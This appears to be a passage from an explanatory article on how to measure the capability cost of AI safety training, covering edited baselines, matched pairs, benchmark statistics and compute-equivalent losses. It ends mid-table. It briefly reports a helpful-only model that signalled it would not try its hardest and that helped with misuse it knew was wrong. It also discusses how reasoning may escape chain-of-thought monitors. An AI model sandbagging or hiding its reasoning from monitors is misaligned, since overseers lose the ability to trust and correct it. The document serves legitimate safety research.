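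| Model | Cost in English | Extra cost in other languages | Unsafe answers, released → edited | General score, released → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | +0.6 | 8% → 30% | 68.9 → 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | +10.9 | 7% → 66% | 69.5 → 68.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | +19.3 | 5% → 84% | 66.0 → 62.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (without its reasoning mode) | 57.4 | −10.3 | 7% → 79% | 69.2 → 65.5 |

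The extra cost is clear for Gemma and Qwen2.5, negligible for Llama and negative for Qwen3. But the English costs of Gemma and Qwen2.5 are far below 50, and even with the extra cost both models stay below 50 in all the other languages. Taken literally, these figures mean that safety training made both models' answers more helpful in every language, with a smaller gain outside English.

Damage from the edit is a more likely explanation, at least for Gemma. On the English prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, the released Gemma refused 22% and the edited one refused none. The judge's instructions practically require it to prefer an answer to a refusal, so the edited model should have won those prompts. Yet its overall win rate on the test was 24%, which suggests that it won very few of the prompts that both models answered. The edited Gemma also lost almost 4 points overall on the general tests, with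 drops of 7.5 on choosing sensible continuations and 5 on following instructions.

Llama has the opposite problem, because the edit barely worked. The edited version gave unsafe answers to only 30% of the harmful prompts, and it refused 8% of the harmless prompts in the English XSTest, compared with 7% for the released model. One would expect a cost of 50 from comparing two similar models, whatever safety training had done to the original.

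These problems affect the absolute cost much more than the differences between languages, which Yoon and colleagues set out to measure. If the edit does the same damage in every language, that damage cancels out when they subtract the English cost. They tested this by comparing the same models on 300 ordinary instructions that should not trigger any safety behaviour. The extra cost outside English fell from 10.9 points to −0.1 for Qwen2.5 and from 19.3 to 6.2 for Gemma. So safety training appears to explain nearly all of Qwen2.5's gap, but roughly a third of Gemma's also appears on prompts unrelated to safety.

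Refusals account for only part of the gap. On OR-Bench-Hard, the gap closely followed the difference in refusal rates. On the other two tests, the released and edited models refused about equally often in most settings, but the judge still preferred one answer to the other. When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the judge's reasons, the most common were that the better answer was more practical or more thorough. They conclude that safety training makes a model withhold detail without saying so, which counting only refusals would miss.

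One of their examples shows how hard this is to establish. Asked how to test security cameras, the released Qwen2.5 gave ten steps and the edited version gave fourteen, so the judge slightly preferred the edited one. It is hard to see what a safety rule would have held back there. Answer length does seem to have had some influence, since the gap between languages shrank by about 30% when Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths. The edited Qwen3 also tended to write longer answers than the original, with a median length ratio of 1.26 in English, so its cost of 57.4 may partly reflect the judge favoring longer answers.

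### Testing the stand-in with a matched pair

Training a matched pair of models avoids the need for editing. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model with 8 billion parameters, on 80,000 examples each. Both copies got the same 60,000 instructions, balanced across the six languages. For the remaining 20,000 examples, the unaligned copy got more ordinary multilingual instructions, while the aligned copy got English safety data that followed the published recipe of another model, OLMo 3. That data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The unaligned copy got no safety data during fine-tuning, so it had no refusal training to remove.

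They measured the safety cost of the pair and set it beside their estimate for the released Qwen3-32B, which used an edited baseline.

| Language | Matched pair, 8 billion parameters | Edited baseline, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |

The English figures differ by half a point, and both methods give English the highest alignment tax. Yoon and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern comes from safety training, not the edit. If the edit had caused the differences between languages, they should not also appear in a pair of unedited models.

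The close match in English is partly luck, however. Each figure rests on only 300 prompts, so chance could move it by about three points. The models differ in size by a factor of four and were trained on different safety data. For the matched pair, Yoon and colleagues also replaced one over-refusal test, OR-Bench, with another, FalseReject, and judged each pair of answers once instead of twice. With so many differences, the two methods could have given the same number for different reasons. The shared ranking is better evidence than the shared number, though it covers only one model family and four languages besides English. Korean is missing because the small models often wrote broken Korean.

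In Chinese the two methods are 14 points apart, and only one of them finds a tax. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 received much more safety training in Chinese than their own model, whose safety data was entirely in English. This is plausible, but they can't check it without data from the company behind Qwen3. If they are right, neither figure is wrong, because the edited baseline estimates the tax for Qwen3-32B as released, while the matched pair measures the tax of the OLMo 3 recipe applied to a small Qwen model. An outsider can't use a matched pair to find the tax on a particular commercial model.

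The pair isn't perfectly matched either. Yoon and colleagues describe the only difference as added safety training, but for the aligned copy they replaced 20,000 multilingual instructions with 20,000 English safety examples. That copy therefore had less practice at ordinary instructions, especially outside English, but the judge still preferred its answers in all four other languages. Something in the safety examples, perhaps their style or level of detail, may have made its answers more useful in general. A third copy trained on only the shared 60,000 examples would have helped to separate the effect of adding the safety examples from that of removing the multilingual instructions.

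The test also left out the models for which it would have been most useful. Yoon and colleagues had the resources to train only one family, and they chose Qwen3, whose alignment tax was lower outside English. Gemma and Qwen2.5, the families with a clearly higher tax outside English, have no matched pair, even though their English taxes look implausibly low.

### When a low cost means that nothing happened

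A low cost can mean that the safety training did very little, so Yoon and colleagues plot the cost in each language against the safety gain. The gain is the edited model's rate of unsafe answers minus the released model's, in percentage points.

In Qwen3-32B, most languages other than English have both a lower alignment tax and a lower safety gain. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the tax is lower because the model's safety behaviour often fails to engage in those languages, not because the training was well judged. Users get fuller answers to harmless questions but less protection from harmful ones. The matched pair fits this account, since its safety data was all in English and its alignment tax was above 50 only in English.

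The evidence is strongest for Korean. The safety gain in Korean was 65 points, compared with 72 in English, and the model refused 9% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 17% in English. In Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, the safety gain was within three points of the English figure. That difference seems too small to explain why the cost was more than 10 points lower. Something else probably contributed, such as the length of the edited model's answers.

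The cost can also be higher without a larger safety gain. Gemma's safety gain was almost the same in Chinese as in English (77 and 78 points), but its cost was 16 points higher in Chinese. Llama had a smaller safety gain and a slightly higher cost in Arabic than in English, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. Ranking languages by cost alone would put Korean in Qwen3 above Chinese in Gemma, although the Chinese speakers were better protected.

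### What laboratories keep in-house

Laboratories can make unsafe versions of their own models directly. Anthropic tests helpful-only versions of its Claude models for dangerous abilities, because testers can't tell what a model knows about biological weapons if it refuses to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published with the models in June, describes the helpful-only versions as ones whose harmlessness Anthropic has trained away. They are therefore also modified models, not copies saved before safety training began.

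This training does not remove all safety behaviour. Anthropic had another model search 2,440 test transcripts, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only Mythos 5, for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. Researchers read the nine that the search flagged. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing before going ahead, and in two it indicated that it would not try its hardest on the most dangerous part of the task. Anthropic thinks this probably had little effect on its results. In a separate set of about 1,450 simulated investigations, the helpful-only version often recognised that it was wrong to help with misuse, but helped anyway. Yoon and colleagues had argued that helpful-only models are not guaranteed to be free of safety training, and these transcripts support that argument.

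Anthropic's general capability scores allow a different comparison. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and when one triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement, and Anthropic kept it for version 5.2 in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

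| Test | Pair | Mythos | Fable | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 5 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro, a harder version | 5 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified, operating a computer | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work | 5.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |

The first four rows average five attempts at each task. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times and Fable 5.1 fifteen times on each of 66 tasks, both at maximum reasoning effort. The standard error of each score was between 1.6 and 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice its own standard error, and the true gap could easily be a few points larger or smaller.

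Comparing Fable with Mythos is cleaner than using an edited model or a matched pair, because only the safeguards differ. But Mythos is not an unsafe model. Mythos 5 went through the same safety training as Fable 5, and Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The September card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive ones in another. The gap between Fable and Mythos therefore measures the performance lost to the classifiers, but not any performance lost to safety training.

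The loss in score from safety classifiers depends heavily on what happens after one triggers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a classifier triggered in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over. If Fable 5 had refused instead, and those attempts were of average difficulty, it would have lost about 18 points rather than 3.7. Opus 4.8 scores 82.7 on this test by itself. If it had done equally well on the attempts it took over, the loss would have been only about 1 point, so either those tasks were harder than average for it or starting partway through lowered its score.

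Most users would notice the safeguards less often than this, since Anthropic said at launch that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The loss can be much greater for people who work in the blocked subjects. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is far ahead of both at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Part of that loss is intended, but the safeguards also affect some harmless work. The June card gives no score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding a program from its compiled form, because the classifiers block that kind of task. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%. An average over the published pairs would leave out this test, where the safeguards may have reduced performance the most.

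## Score losses on capability benchmarks

Most published figures for the alignment tax are benchmark deltas, or differences in test score. A researcher runs a set of general ability tests on a model, gives the model safety training, runs the tests again and subtracts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues write this as:

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

Φ is the model's score on the chosen tests, usually an average. The formula doesn't define which model "before" refers to, so the baseline is whichever model the researchers start from.

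Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the same comparison as a limit. They look for the safest model whose general performance is no more than a small tolerance, ε, below that of the model before alignment. They call the earlier model unaligned and give Llama 3 8B as an example, but their experiments start from the Instruct version, which answered only 2% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench harmfully before any further training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues make the same switch. In both studies, the delta therefore measures the loss from an additional round of safety training. Any loss from the original developer's safety training is already in both scores, so it cancels out.

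### One reasoning model, two taxes

The choice of safety data can matter as much as the choice of baseline. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its makers trained an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. This training made the model much better at hard problems, but also made it answer far more harmful requests.

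Huang and colleagues then gave safety training to two copies of s1.1-32B, using the same settings and five passes through 1,000 examples for each. Every example had a harmful question, a passage of thinking and a refusal. In the DirectRefusal dataset, the thinking was always "I should not answer this question!" In the SafeChain dataset, it was a long explanation of what was wrong with the particular request. The table gives scores on three tests and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, as judged by a separate moderation model.

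| Model | AIME24, competition mathematics | GPQA, graduate-level science | MATH500, mathematics | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The tax on the average score is 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated the model's harmful answers, while SafeChain only halved them, so the smaller tax doesn't make SafeChain the better dataset.

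Both figures use s1.1-32B as the baseline. Measured against Qwen-32B-Instruct, the model before reasoning training, the tax is 8.3 points with DirectRefusal and −15.6 with SafeChain, a net gain. DirectRefusal left the model worse than Qwen-32B-Instruct on all three tests, so a developer would have kept more ability by skipping the reasoning training. However, Qwen-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time.

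Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, using only GPQA to measure ability. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a DeepSeek model, by only 1.0 point, but reduced its harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the score of the other, LIMO, by 8.1 points, and LIMO's harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

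SafeChain's reasoning came from a larger DeepSeek model, which Huang and colleagues suspect is why the smaller one lost so little. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a follow-up, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. On s1.1-32B, the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the average score on four tests from 68.4 to 47.0. The rewritten ones lowered it only to 60.1, with a slightly lower average safety score (93.9 against 97.0). Much of the tax here apparently came from the examples' unfamiliar style rather than from learning to refuse.

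The follow-up also repeats part of the original experiment, with the same starting model, safety dataset, number of passes and learning rate. The losses on GPQA are close, at 23.2 points in the first study and 24.7 in the second, but on MATH500 they are 42.8 and 18.2. The untouched model's AIME24 score also differs, at 40.0 in the first study and 26.7 in the second. Xie and colleagues let the model write at most 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, which could lower scores on problems that need long reasoning. This limit can't easily explain the MATH500 results, since the untouched model's score on that benchmark was almost the same in both studies. Differences in grading, or chance variation between training runs, may be responsible.

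### Updates that leave general tasks alone

Niu and colleagues try to prevent the loss during training. A language model consists largely of grids of numbers called weight matrices. Each matrix W takes a list of numbers k, which represents the text so far, and turns it into an output Wk. Safety training adds some change Δ to the matrix. If Δk = 0 for every k that general tasks produce, then:

(W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk = Wk

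The output on those tasks stays the same, but Δ can still change the output for other inputs, such as harmful requests. The changes that satisfy this condition form a null space.

Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model and recorded the inputs to each matrix. They then trained the model for safety with reinforcement learning, using a safety classifier to score its answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in directions the recorded inputs hardly used.

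The table shows how many points two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost under this method and under two older ones. Negative figures are gains.

| Test | Llama 3, null-space | Llama 3, SafeRLHF | Qwen2.5, null-space | Qwen2.5, W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 0.15 | 4.88 | −0.03 | 1.46 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level knowledge | 0.71 | 7.68 | 0.04 | 9.14 |
| AlpacaEval, open-ended instructions | 2.92 | 43.60 | 0.02 | 18.39 |
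| GSM8K, school mathematics | −0.98 | 23.73 | −0.31 | 23.80 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 0.45 | 14.35 | −0.25 | 37.65 |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems | 0.70 | 2.40 | −1.20 | 22.65 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | −0.06 | 4.41 | 0.02 | 1.84 |

The older methods caused large losses in mathematics. The coding losses were small in points, but Llama 3's 4.41-point loss on LiveCodeBench was a third of its original score of 13.37. The null-space method's losses were close to zero almost everywhere. Niu and colleagues report a maximum loss of 2.67 points, but their table shows 2.92 for Llama 3 on AlpacaEval.

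Of the methods compared, SafeRLHF and W-DOOR damage these two models the most. BFPO lowered Llama 3's score by at most 0.24 points on any test and raised its GSM8K score by 2.88, but it trains on general data as well as safety data. The null-space method has about the same small tax without using general data in the training itself, and it left Llama 3 safer than BFPO did on most of the safety tests. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, harmful answers fell from 7.5% to 4.2% with BFPO and to 0.2% with the null-space method.

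The near-zero losses come with caveats. The equation guarantees unchanged outputs only if Δk is exactly zero and the inputs are like those in the sample. Real text uses nearly every direction a little, so Niu and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its use falls below a threshold. A larger sample of general text protected more ability but left less room for safety training to work. Their starting models were also already fairly safe, and teaching them to refuse a few more requests is a smaller change than repairing a model like s1.1-32B, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts.

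The choice of tests favours the method too, because the mathematics in the sample came from GSM8K, which also supplies one of the tests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, whose method similarly removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with general abilities, tested how much the choice of sample matters. They measured factual knowledge with SimpleQA, a test of short questions. Their Qwen model scored 3.33 before safety training and 1.57 after it. The score was 1.94 when they protected the model with examples of helpful answers and 3.17 when they used examples about truthfulness. A method like this mostly preserves the abilities its designers sampled, so a fair measurement of the tax needs tests of abilities outside the sample.

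### Why points mislead

An alignment tax of 2 points can matter much more when the model's original score is high. If safety training lowers a score from 98 to 96, the error rate rises from 2% to 4%, and users see twice as many wrong answers. If it lowers a score from 52 to 50, the error rate rises from 48% to 50%, which few users would notice.

Measuring a loss by the increase in wrong answers instead of the drop in score can change which loss looks worse. SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's score by 7.1 points on GPQA and 4.2 on MATH500, but the number of wrong answers rose by 17% on GPQA and 50% on MATH500, where the model had made few mistakes before.

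When a model's score is very low, the share of its correct answers that it loses is more informative than the number of points it loses. In the study by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen model's SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 0.53 after two stages of safety training. It lost only 2.8 points, but that was 84% of its correct answers. Across the study's six general tests, the average loss is 5.1 points, or 21% if each loss is first converted into a percentage of the starting score. SimpleQA has little effect on the 5.1-point average but accounts for about two thirds of the 21%.

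Averaging safety scores with capability scores can hide the tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report an "average gain" of 33.98% from the same training, even though scores fell on all six general tests. The figure is the mean of ten percentage changes, four of them on safety tests. The score on one of these, WildChat, rose from 16.0 to 65.8, which alone contributes 31 of the 34 percentage points. The researchers describe the figure as a compact summary and advise readers to consult the individual scores.

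### How much of the loss is chance

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked, so luck affects every score. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model gets about 80% of 500 questions right, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the researcher tests the safe and unsafe models independently, for example on different samples of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. A measured tax of 2 points would be smaller than its standard error, and the true tax could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +7 points.

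Most of the null-space method's gains and losses are within this range. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so Llama 3's score of 75.44 alone has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The 0.98-point gain on that test is therefore no evidence that safety training improved the model's mathematics, though it is reasonable evidence that any loss was small.

The averages in Huang and colleagues' study are noisier than they look because they give equal weight to tests of very different sizes. AIME24 has 30 questions, GPQA 198 and MATH500 500. SafeChain lowered the AIME24 score by 10 points, from 12 correct answers to 9, and that drop accounts for almost half of its 7.1-point average tax. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the 7.1 points is about 4.5, so the loss could be mostly chance. DirectRefusal's 30.9-point tax has a standard error of about 4 and is certainly real.

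Counting all 728 questions equally gives a SafeChain tax of 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 2. This estimate is smaller but gives stronger evidence that a tax exists, using the same answers. Equal weighting raises the DirectRefusal tax from 30.9 points to 36.8.

A paired test reduces the noise by using the fact that researchers normally put the same questions to both models. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, doesn't contribute to the difference between them. Only two counts matter: the questions that the model got right before safety training and wrong afterwards (b), and those that it got wrong before and right afterwards (c). Then, approximately:

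tax = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of √(b + c) / n

Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right before safety training and 390 afterwards, a tax of 2 points. If the two versions' answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 166 questions, and the standard error would be 2.6 points. But safety training usually leaves most answers unchanged. If the model loses 25 correct answers and gains 15, the versions disagree on only 40 questions and the standard error is 1.3 points. If it loses 10 and gains none, the standard error is 0.6 points, and the same 2-point tax is very unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers could make this calculation possible without running more tests, by publishing how many correct answers the model lost and how many it gained. Huang and colleagues and Niu and colleagues report their main results as total scores, from which readers can't work out either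 count.

Pairing removes the random variation that comes from the choice of questions, but not the variation that comes from training, since a second run with the same data and settings produces a slightly different model. The two studies' DirectRefusal losses on MATH500 differ by almost 25 points, many times more than the choice of questions could explain. A study that trains only one safe model can therefore report a misleading tax for the technique, however precisely it tests that model.

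### Losses that the tests miss

Even a precise delta measures only what the tests can detect. One limit is saturation, when the best models score close to 100% on a test. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, reached this point in September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 98%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the model also solved the last problem in the set that no earlier AI had solved. If a safe model scores 98%, the largest tax the test can show is 2 points, even if an unsafe version could solve much harder problems.

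Harder tests make the tax difficult to measure in other ways. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes a newer Epoch benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Each problem is worth about 1.5 points, and if two models tested independently each solved about half of them, the standard error of the difference would be 8.6 points. A model that solves none of the problems before safety training has no score to lose, so its measured tax can't be above zero.

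Some tests also have faults. In its latest reviews of other benchmarks, Epoch graded one as verified and three as flawed, and four others provided too little information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Capability benchmarks rarely trigger refusals, so a model could keep its full score on MATH500 while refusing many harmless questions. Accuracy scores also leave out calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, and they cover open-ended work poorly. In the null-space experiments, Llama 3's largest loss was on AlpacaEval, the only one of the seven tests that compares the whole answers models give to ordinary requests.

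Averaging many tests into one index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, doesn't solve these problems, because gains in one area can hide losses in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Mantell and Stewart, also published by Epoch, put Fable 5.1's overall score at 166, so the two publications differ on that model by as much as the gap Lee reports between the two models.

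Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why benchmark scores may not match how well models do useful work. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the tests. Epoch therefore gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In this October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

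*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with the next versions of the two models and four other models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

Epoch did not compare any model with a less safe version of itself, so these results don't measure an alignment tax. But a model can evidently lead the index and still fall short on realistic work. If safety training made a model a little less thorough or less willing to make a judgement, people using it for long projects might notice the difference even if its index score didn't change. Detecting such a loss would take a matched pair of models, the same realistic tasks for both, and graders who don't know which model did the work. That is much slower and more expensive than running a benchmark.

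## Restating the loss as compute

Adding points lost on a mathematics test to points lost on a translation test makes little sense. Some researchers therefore restate a drop in ability as a compute-equivalent loss, because the price of computation doesn't depend on the test. The loss in inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer requests, is the extra computation the safe model needs to match the unsafe one. The loss in training compute is the share of its training compute that the unsafe model could have skipped and still matched the safe one.

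### More computation for each answer

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposes measuring the lost performance as extra inference compute, because compute translates more directly into money than a benchmark score does. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to regain the performance it lost, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers to the same request and a person or program picks the best.

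Leike gives two examples. A model that always needs best-of-2 has a tax of 100%, and a model that needs best-of-4 for 10% of its tasks has a tax of 40% (4 × 10%). Leike counts differently in the two examples. In the first, he counts one of the two answers as extra, because the model would have written the other anyway, but in the second he counts all four. Counting all four is correct if the model answers every request once, a checker rejects one answer in ten, and the model replaces each rejected answer with the best of four new ones. If the original is one of the four candidates, only three answers are extra and the tax is 30%. The tax is also 30% if the developer knows in advance which tasks are hard and asks for four answers at once. None of these figures includes the compute used to choose between the answers, which can be substantial if another model has to read them all.

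The same loss in points can also equal very different amounts of compute. In the earlier invented example, the helpful-only model scored 72 and the safe model 70, so the safe model has to solve two more tasks in every hundred to match it. The table shows how much extra compute that would take under three assumptions.

| Assumption about the safe model | Extra answers per 100 tasks | Tax |
|---|---|---|
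| Every attempt at any task has a 70% chance of success, and a checker spots each failure | 2.9 | 2.9% |
| Every attempt has a 70% chance, but the checker can only pick the better of two answers | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| The model fails the same 30 tasks every time | No number is enough | No finite tax |

In the first row, each retry of a failed task works 70% of the time, so about 2.9 retries produce two more successes. In the second row, the developer doesn't know which tasks need a second answer and runs best-of-2 on a random 9.5% of them. Real models fall between the first row and the last, because success depends on chance for some tasks and on ability for others. Programming tasks with automatic tests are closest to the first row. For essays or advice, there may be no reliable checker.

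### Expensive measures for a few tasks

The usual objection to safety measures that need a lot of compute is that a company using them will lose customers to one that doesn't. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, replies that the objection assumes the company pays the tax on every action. If a measure multiplies the cost of an action by m, and the developer applies it to a share f of the model's work, then:

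average tax = f × (m − 1)

In Gooen's example, a developer spends 100 times as much on 0.1% of actions, for an average tax of about 10%. The extra spending could go to heavy monitoring while the model works, or to running the action on a different model chosen for its transparency and reliability. Gooen suggests two ways to limit the extra spending to a small share of actions. Developers can learn to recognise critical tasks, such as building a frontier AI model or migrating a large company's database. They can also design the work so that the dangerous steps pass through a few controlled points, as companies do when they give only a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account.

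The arithmetic is right, but the result is very sensitive to f. Gooen estimates that less than 1% of tasks carry catastrophic risk. At 0.1% the tax is about 10%, but at 1% it is 99%, which nearly doubles the company's costs. Screening mistakes can also raise the tax. Suppose that 0.1% of actions are dangerous and the screening program catches all of them, but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The expensive measure then applies to about 1.1% of actions, and the tax is about 109%, of which about 91% is spent on harmless actions.

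The share also has to be measured in compute, not actions. If the dangerous actions are long projects that each use ten times the average compute, 0.1% of actions accounts for about 1% of compute. The share can vary widely between kinds of work, as it did for the classifiers on Fable 5.

A much higher tax is acceptable for a one-off job than for a commercial product. Leike considers using AI systems to search for a single solution to the alignment problem that would work for all future models. The total cost, including the tax, would then only need to be less than humanity could raise in time. Unless the cost without the tax was already close to that limit, even a tenfold or hundredfold tax would matter little.

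### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A monitor, which can be another model, can read the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes out and look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a way to make this monitoring easier by using more inference compute. OpenAI trained a family of models across two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It tested each model at many levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes before answering.

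A small model reasoning at length could match the capability of a large model reasoning briefly, measured by average pass rate on three tests of mathematics, science and programming. The small model's reasoning was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for every word it writes, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text. The small model needed more inference compute in total, and OpenAI calls this extra compute the monitorability tax.

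Total inference compute is the number of tokens a model writes multiplied by the compute it uses per token. Suppose a small model uses a quarter as much compute per token as a large one but has to write ten times as many tokens to do as well. It uses 2.5 times as much compute in total, so the tax is 150%.

OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer could instead spend the extra compute on letting the large model reason for longer, and it would then do slightly better than the small one. The tax is then this difference in capability at equal compute. This is the fairer figure for a developer with a fixed budget, because it accounts for the other ways the compute could have been used. A developer who needs only a certain level of performance will care more about the extra compute.

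These results come from one training run per model size, and the medium-sized model's monitorability was far from the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the tradeoff might differ on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI also did not count the time users spend waiting for the longer reasoning.

### From a loss curve to training compute

Most researchers study training compute using the pretraining loss, because it changes smoothly as a model grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a sample of text. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

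Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, convert a higher loss into training compute. They fit a curve to unmodified models of several sizes:

loss = αC^(−β)

C is the training compute, and α and β are constants chosen to fit the data. Suppose the unmodified model and the safe model both used compute C₀, and their losses are L₀ and the slightly higher Lₛ. The next step is to find the compute C* at which an unmodified model would have had the safe model's loss. Dividing Lₛ = αC*^(−β) by L₀ = αC₀^(−β) removes α and gives:

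C*/C₀ = (Lₛ/L₀)^(−1/β)

compute penalty = 1 − C*/C₀

If the safe model's loss is 0.3% higher and β is 0.05, C*/C₀ is 1.003^(−20), or 0.942, and the penalty is about 6%. If β is 0.1, the penalty is about 3%. For small increases in loss, the penalty is roughly the percentage increase divided by β, so a small percentage error in β changes the penalty about as much as the same percentage error in the increase.

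The conversion is useful because equal changes in loss don't need equal amounts of compute. Shilov and colleagues point out that going from a loss of 10 to 9, where predictions are nearly random, takes much less compute than going from 3 to 2. On the curve with β at 0.1, the first step multiplies the compute required by about 2.9 and the second by 58.

The compute penalty is not the same quantity as Leike's T%. It measures how much of its training the unmodified model could have skipped, whereas T% measures how much more the safe model needs. If the safe method's curve has the same slope as the unmodified one, the two are related by:

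extra compute needed = penalty / (1 − penalty)

A 5% penalty then means 5.3% more compute, which is nearly the same figure. But a 50% penalty means 100% more compute, and a 67% penalty means about 200% more, so readers need to know whether a large figure is the penalty or the extra compute.

### Taking biology out of a small model

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, wanted to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject without damaging the rest of its knowledge. They used biology as a stand-in for the dangerous subject. They trained a 254-million-parameter model, almost 700 times smaller than GPT-3, on English Wikipedia, where articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text.

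Their method, selective gradient masking, sets aside a small part of the network for biology. When the model reads an article labelled as biology, training changes only that part. On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switch the biology part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Training on the remaining articles changes the whole network as usual. At the end, the researchers set the biology part to zero, which deletes what it learned.

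They compared this with two data filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles before training. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which often contain biology. All the models, including a baseline trained on everything, had the same compute budget. To convert losses into compute, Shilov and colleagues trained unfiltered models of four sizes, from 34 to 254 million parameters, and fitted a separate curve for each group of subjects. The table gives the compute penalties, and a negative figure means the model did better than the baseline.

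| Method | General knowledge (culture, geography, history) | Adjacent fields (medicine, chemistry, environment) | Biology |
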